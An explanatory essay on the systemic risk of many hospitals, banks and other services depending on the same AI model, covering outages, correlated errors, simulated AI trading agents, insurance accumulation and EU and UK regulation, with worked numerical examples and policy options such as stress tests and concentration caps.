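Suppose a customer can use either of two providers, each unavailable for 0.5 per cent of the time, or 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down at once for only about 13 minutes a year. But a network failure that cuts off both for four hours leaves the customer without service for that time, however reliable the models are.

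The backup also needs enough spare capacity for everyone who switches. For n equal-sized providers to absorb the loss of any one of them, each can use at most (n − 1)/n of its capacity in normal times, which is half with two providers and three-quarters with four. A provider has little reason to pay for idle computers unless customers reserve them.

A bank could test a second provider by sending it a small share of ordinary work all year. Unlike an unused contract, this would show whether the connection works and how the second provider's answers differ from the main provider's.

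A fixed model version lets each customer decide when to upgrade, so customers switch on different dates. But an old version keeps its flaws, and the provider may eventually retire it.

Staged releases limit the number of people a bad update reaches, provided each stage lasts long enough to reveal the fault. For example, detecting a rise in serious errors from 2 to 3 per cent requires checking about 1,400 notes. If 1,000 hospitals each check 100 notes a month, a release to ten of them would take about six weeks to reach that number, and a release to 50 would take about nine days. Urgent security fixes could not wait that long, so providers need a faster procedure for them.

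To keep an open-weight model on site for outages and withdrawals, the hospital has to buy and maintain computers, and the model may be less capable. A copy on rented computers costs less to set up but can fail when the cloud company does.

Manual procedures work better if staff know which tasks to do first. Suppose a bank's analysts can clear only 200 of its 1,000 daily fraud alerts without AI. If the riskiest 200 account for 80 per cent of possible losses, and a simple rule can identify them, the analysts can still prevent most of the losses. The rule has to work without the model, and staff need to practise using the rule.

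Limits on irreversible actions are useful even before anyone notices a fault. If a bank's AI agent can send at most £1 million an hour without approval, and the bank takes six hours to discover a problem, the agent can lose no more than £6 million. If 1,000 banks use the same agent with the same limit, the total could reach £6 billion, so a limit that is safe for each bank may still be too high for the financial system.

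### Extra models cannot replace missing data

Adding models helps little if they all learned from data that lacked the same information. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) finds that a developer with one dataset can sometimes train several accurate models that seldom all fail on the same person, depending on why the models fail.

Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare condition, and several companies train diagnostic models on the same 1,000 records. The chance that none of the records includes the condition is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37 per cent. If none does, every model may miss it. To reduce the chance of having no such record to 1 per cent, the companies need about 4,600 records, however many models they train.

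Cohen and colleagues prove a general result of the same form. In the worst case, the amount of data needed to reduce the chance of a joint failure to γ grows in proportion to log(1/γ). They warn that running several models provides "false security" in such cases unless the models have independent sources of data.

Some mistakes come from chance in training instead. Developers often start training from random settings, so two models can differ even if they learn from the same data. If each training run has an independent 20 per cent chance of producing a model that misjudges a particular patient, the models from three runs will all misjudge that patient 0.8 per cent of the time. Cohen and colleagues prove that repeated training can reduce joint failures in this way if the method is accurate enough for that patient and its predictions rarely depend on which sample of data it received.

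Cohen and colleagues also discuss splitting a fixed dataset in two and training a model on each half. Each model may be less accurate than one trained on all the data, but the two can fail together less often than two copies of the more accurate model. These results are theorems about yes-or-no classification. The researchers leave for future work the case where models share pretrained components, as many products built on foundation models do.

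A hospital may benefit more from a source of information that the main model was not trained on, such as an up-to-date drug database, than from another model.

### Can AI investors be stopped from selling together?

In financial markets, changing when and how AI agents act may do more to reduce systemic risk than changing which models they use. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulated AI agents that manage people's savings. Each agent formed a view of 20 American shares, chose a portfolio, checked its risk and traded. The simulation used 33 years of real share prices, and the agents' trades also moved prices.

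Many agents also followed automatic safety rules. Some sold shares when prices became more volatile, and some halved their holdings after losing more than 15 per cent. These rules can protect one client, but prices fall further if millions of agents sell at once.

Kohli measured how far the agents' trading pushed the market down in the worst 1 per cent of five-day periods, assuming they managed 5 per cent of the market. He then compared several remedies:

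| Remedy | Change in the worst falls caused by agents |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one with 80 per cent of users | None detectable |
| Large random changes to each agent's views | 12% larger |
| Spreading each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
| Limiting the agents' total trading on busy days | 35% smaller |
| Giving clients' safety rules different settings | 52% smaller |
| The last three remedies together | 63% smaller |

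Using more providers made no detectable difference because the agents' views mostly moved money from one share to another, while the safety rules moved money out of shares altogether. Random changes to the agents' views caused so much extra trading that they also reduced clients' returns. The combination of three remedies had no measurable cost to clients.

The best remedy depended on which selling rule the agents shared. When they all sold in response to volatility, giving them different settings reduced the worst falls by 65 per cent, while slowing their trading reduced them by 19 per cent. When they all sold after losses, slower trading reduced the worst falls by 34 per cent, and different settings made no clear difference.

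Having more providers did help when only one model was wrong. In another test, Kohli made one provider's agents too pessimistic for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05 per cent if that provider had 80 per cent of users, but by 0.19 per cent if it was one of ten equal providers. When the same error affected every provider, the fall was about 1.2 per cent in both cases, and the three trading remedies roughly halved it.

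Kohli also replayed the 2020 crash with agents that managed 10 per cent of the market. The agents deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points without the remedies and 2.5 points with them, although the second figure is very uncertain.

The agents were simple programs, not language models, and the simulation had no traders who deliberately bought when the agents sold too much, so the sizes of these effects may be wrong. The distinction between similar opinions and simultaneous actions is still useful outside finance. For example, if hospitals' AI agents order drugs automatically, different reorder levels could prevent a sudden rush of orders even if every hospital uses the same model.

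### Why insurers fear a shared model

When claims are independent, an insurer needs only a little more money than the average year's claims. Suppose it sells 1,000 policies that each pay £1 million after a serious AI failure, and each client has a 1 per cent chance of such a failure each year, so claims average £10 million a year. The insurer wants enough money to pay every claim in all but one year in 1,000, and its investors want an 8 per cent return on the amount above that average.

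If failures are independent, the insurer needs £21 million, and the premium before administrative costs is about £10,900 per client. If all 1,000 clients always fail together, the insurer needs £1 billion, and the premium rises to about £89,200. The expected loss per client is £10,000 in both cases.

Few clients would pay almost nine times their expected loss. Leung and colleagues similarly conclude that, for foundation models, a premium that covered the largest joint loss would exceed what customers were willing to pay. Hurricanes also cause many claims at once, but insurers can measure a storm's strength and balance policies in one region with policies elsewhere. A problem with a shared AI model can affect all its customers, wherever they are.

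Many older insurance policies do not mention AI, so it is unclear what they cover. This "silent" cover could leave an insurer with thousands of claims it had not planned for. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) cites a survey by the insurance broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals reported that clients had already had losses linked to AI.

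Some insurers have responded by excluding AI-related losses from their policies, which leaves clients to bear those losses. Since 1 January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion for several kinds of policy, including those that protect company directors.

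Other insurers sell new cover for AI risks. Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018, Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026, and AIUC advertises cover of up to $50 million for AI agents. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers had a visible position on 461 of the combinations. They offered cover in 53 per cent of these, excluded it in 20 per cent and were unclear in the rest. These figures come from public marketing and filings, so they don't show what insurers would pay after a claim. None of the products covered the combined losses that one AI provider's failure could cause across many insured companies.

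Demand for AI insurance seems strong. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports a survey of 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in six countries. More than 90 per cent saw a need for AI cover, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10 per cent more for it. But companies that had suffered severe AI failures were especially keen to buy, so an insurer that charged everyone the same price could attract the riskiest clients.

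### How large could the insured losses be?

Insurers agree that losses could accumulate, but they have little evidence of how much. Swiss Re Institute's *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (2026) identifies reliance on a few cloud and AI companies as an accumulation risk. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warns that flaws in widely used models could cause losses across industries and countries. It considers such losses hard to model with existing methods, according to Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. Gallagher Re also points out in Global Reinsurance that standard AI tests do not help much, because they measure how well a model performs and not whether its failures would hit many insured firms together.

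Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* gives an industry estimate of $5 billion to $15 billion in losses from an outage at a technology company in November 2025. The outage was probably Cloudflare's, which disrupted much more than AI services, so the estimate is a poor guide to the cost of losing an AI model. It also does not show how much insurers had to pay.

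All these organisations have a commercial interest in the subject. Swiss Re sells insurance to other insurers, and Gallagher Re arranges it. Gallagher Re produced its white paper with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo, which sells AI cover (Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re report warns traditional insurance is failing to cover AI-related liabilities*). Jia and others wrote for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies. For the Zurich and St. Gallen report, 36 of the 50 interviews were with Zurich's own executives.

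Insurers' warnings about joint losses may be right, even though insurers gain if customers worry enough to buy new policies or if governments agree to pay for the worst losses. Insurers also lose money if they underestimate joint losses, so they have good reason to study them.

The Zurich and St. Gallen report treats rising premiums, lower limits and new exclusions as possible early signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable. These changes could also mean that insurers lack data. Insurers have not all moved in the same direction. Cueto cites an August Reuters report that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their cyber policies applied to AI instead of adding exclusions.

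Leung and colleagues compare several ways to pay for losses that are too large for ordinary policies:

| Arrangement | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's guarantee | The AI company compensates customers for certain claims | No provider will accept unlimited liability |
| Mutual insurer | Users in one sector share small losses and buy cover for large ones | The members may all use the same model |
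| Reinsurance pool | Insurers share the losses from one provider's failure | It is hard to define who belongs in the pool |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors pay after a defined event, such as a long outage | The event may not match customers' losses |
| Government backstop | The state pays above a set amount | Companies may take less care |

A catastrophe bond would work better for an outage than for a shared error, because anyone can see when a service stops. The Zurich and St. Gallen report also suggests that governments may have to share the largest losses, as some do for terrorism and natural disasters. A government backstop would spread the cost among taxpayers, but it would reduce the chance of a failure only if it came with safety requirements.

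Insurers could also help find shared errors. A large insurer receives claims from hospitals, banks and law firms, so it may notice a pattern that no single client can see. To do so, it would need claims records that identify the underlying model as well as the product. Jia and colleagues suggest that policies could also require model audits and incident reports.

### What the law already covers

The EU's AI Act ties systemic risk to a model's reach in the EU market as well as to its capabilities. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the Act's computing threshold. Reach is one of the criteria, and the Act presumes it is high when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

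This partly answers the objection that computing power is a poor measure of dependence. But 200 hospitals that cannot work without a model would not meet the test on their own, even though 10,000 firms that use one to write occasional letters would.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to test them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. It does not require providers to reserve spare capacity or help customers move to a rival. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act concentrates on cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

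Financial law deals more directly with dependence on suppliers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks must keep a register of their technology contracts and plan how to leave suppliers that support critical work. European supervisors can also oversee the most important suppliers directly. Their first list of these suppliers, in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell access to AI models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

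The UK has a similar regime, in which the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical. The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. It urged the government to act during 2026.

The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, has suggested indicators for tracking banks' dependence on AI suppliers. In October 2025 it found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI and had trouble getting comparable data.

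Financial supervisors cannot see the whole problem even if they monitor every bank. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that the main AI developers are outside supervisors' authority, and that an AI failure in an energy grid or telephone network could paralyse digital payments. Such a failure could harm even a bank that does not use the model.

The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity law comes closer to covering this risk, because it applies to energy, transport, health care, banking and cloud services. It also lets authorities jointly assess the security of important supply chains. But none of these laws requires anyone to count how many essential services would stop if a particular model failed.

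Regulators could keep a register in which each hospital, bank and power company reports which essential tasks depend on which model, how long those tasks can be delayed and whether it has tested a replacement. They could limit the paperwork by asking only about tasks whose failure would endanger people or stop an essential service. They would have to keep the details secret, because a complete public register would help attackers choose a target.

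Organisations could report some information without revealing their individual figures. Kohli describes a system in which investment companies combine their trading figures so that the regulator sees only a total with a little random noise. In his simulation with ten million clients, a trading limit based on the noisy total worked as well as one based on the exact total. With only 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the limit on many more days. A similar system for hospitals would probably need to combine reports over a longer period.

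### Would stronger rules help?

Public stress tests would probably be the best place to start. Regulators could ask hospitals, banks and other services what they would do if a model they all depend on became unavailable. Suppose ten banks each plan to move 100,000 requests an hour to the same backup provider, which has room for 300,000. Each bank's plan would pass a test on its own, but a joint test would show that together they need more than three times the available capacity.

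The Treasury Committee has called for AI-specific stress tests in British finance. A test on paper is cheap but may miss practical problems, while a test that switches off a live system could harm customers. Neither kind of test would reveal an error that nobody has thought to test for.

Another proposal, mandated portability, would require providers to make it easier for customers to move to a competitor. The EU's Data Act already gives customers of cloud services a right to switch, generally after no more than two months' notice and a transition of up to 30 days. That may help after a permanent withdrawal, but it is far too slow for an outage.

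Common technical standards could make it faster to switch models, but a hospital, for example, would still have to test the new model's answers. Providers could also object that a fixed standard would delay new features. A flaw in the standard's software could affect all providers at once.

Cecchetti and colleagues propose making AI providers and users bear an appropriate share of the risk. They also suggest adjusting banks' capital requirements and strengthening circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far. Greater liability would encourage providers to be careful, but a provider with annual sales of $60 billion could not pay for a failure that cost the economy $200 billion.

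Charges for similarity would make firms pay for the risk they add by choosing the same model as everyone else. In the example of two banks that share a loan model, switching one to the slightly worse model would cost that bank £1 million a year but save the public £3.8 million. A charge of £3.8 million for sharing would persuade one bank to switch. If the other model failed in 8 per cent of years, switching would cost the bank £4 million, so it would pay the charge and keep the better model, which would also be better for society.

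Setting the charge would be very difficult. Regulators would need to know how often two models fail together on the bank's own work, and rare failures provide little data. Companies might also choose models that look different in the regulator's test but share a serious weakness.

In financial markets, a charge based on agents' behaviour might work better than one based on the concentration of AI providers. Across 240 simulated economies, Kohli found that an index based on agents' total trading, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56 per cent of the variation in later extreme falls. Provider concentration explained none of it. But the index would not detect many hospitals making the same wrong diagnosis.

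The bluntest proposal is to cap how much of a sector's work can depend on one model. For example, a government could forbid any one model from handling more than half of a country's hospital notes. Suppose hospitals produce ten million notes a year, and the best model makes a serious error in 1 per cent of them and the next best in 1.5 per cent. Moving half the notes from the best model to the second would cause 25,000 extra serious errors a year, but an outage of either model would affect half as many hospitals.

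A cap on reliance on any one model would not be worthwhile if doctors could easily type their own notes during an outage. It would also fail if the different models ran in the same data centre, or if regulators counted products without checking which model each one used. And since a shared model can sometimes be safer than several worse ones, a cap could increase harm in both ordinary and extreme years.

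A cap is easier to justify for a task such as ambulance dispatch, where neighbouring services need to cover for one another and cannot wait for a repair. Even there, regulators would first need to show that a second model was nearly as good and did not depend on the same cloud company.
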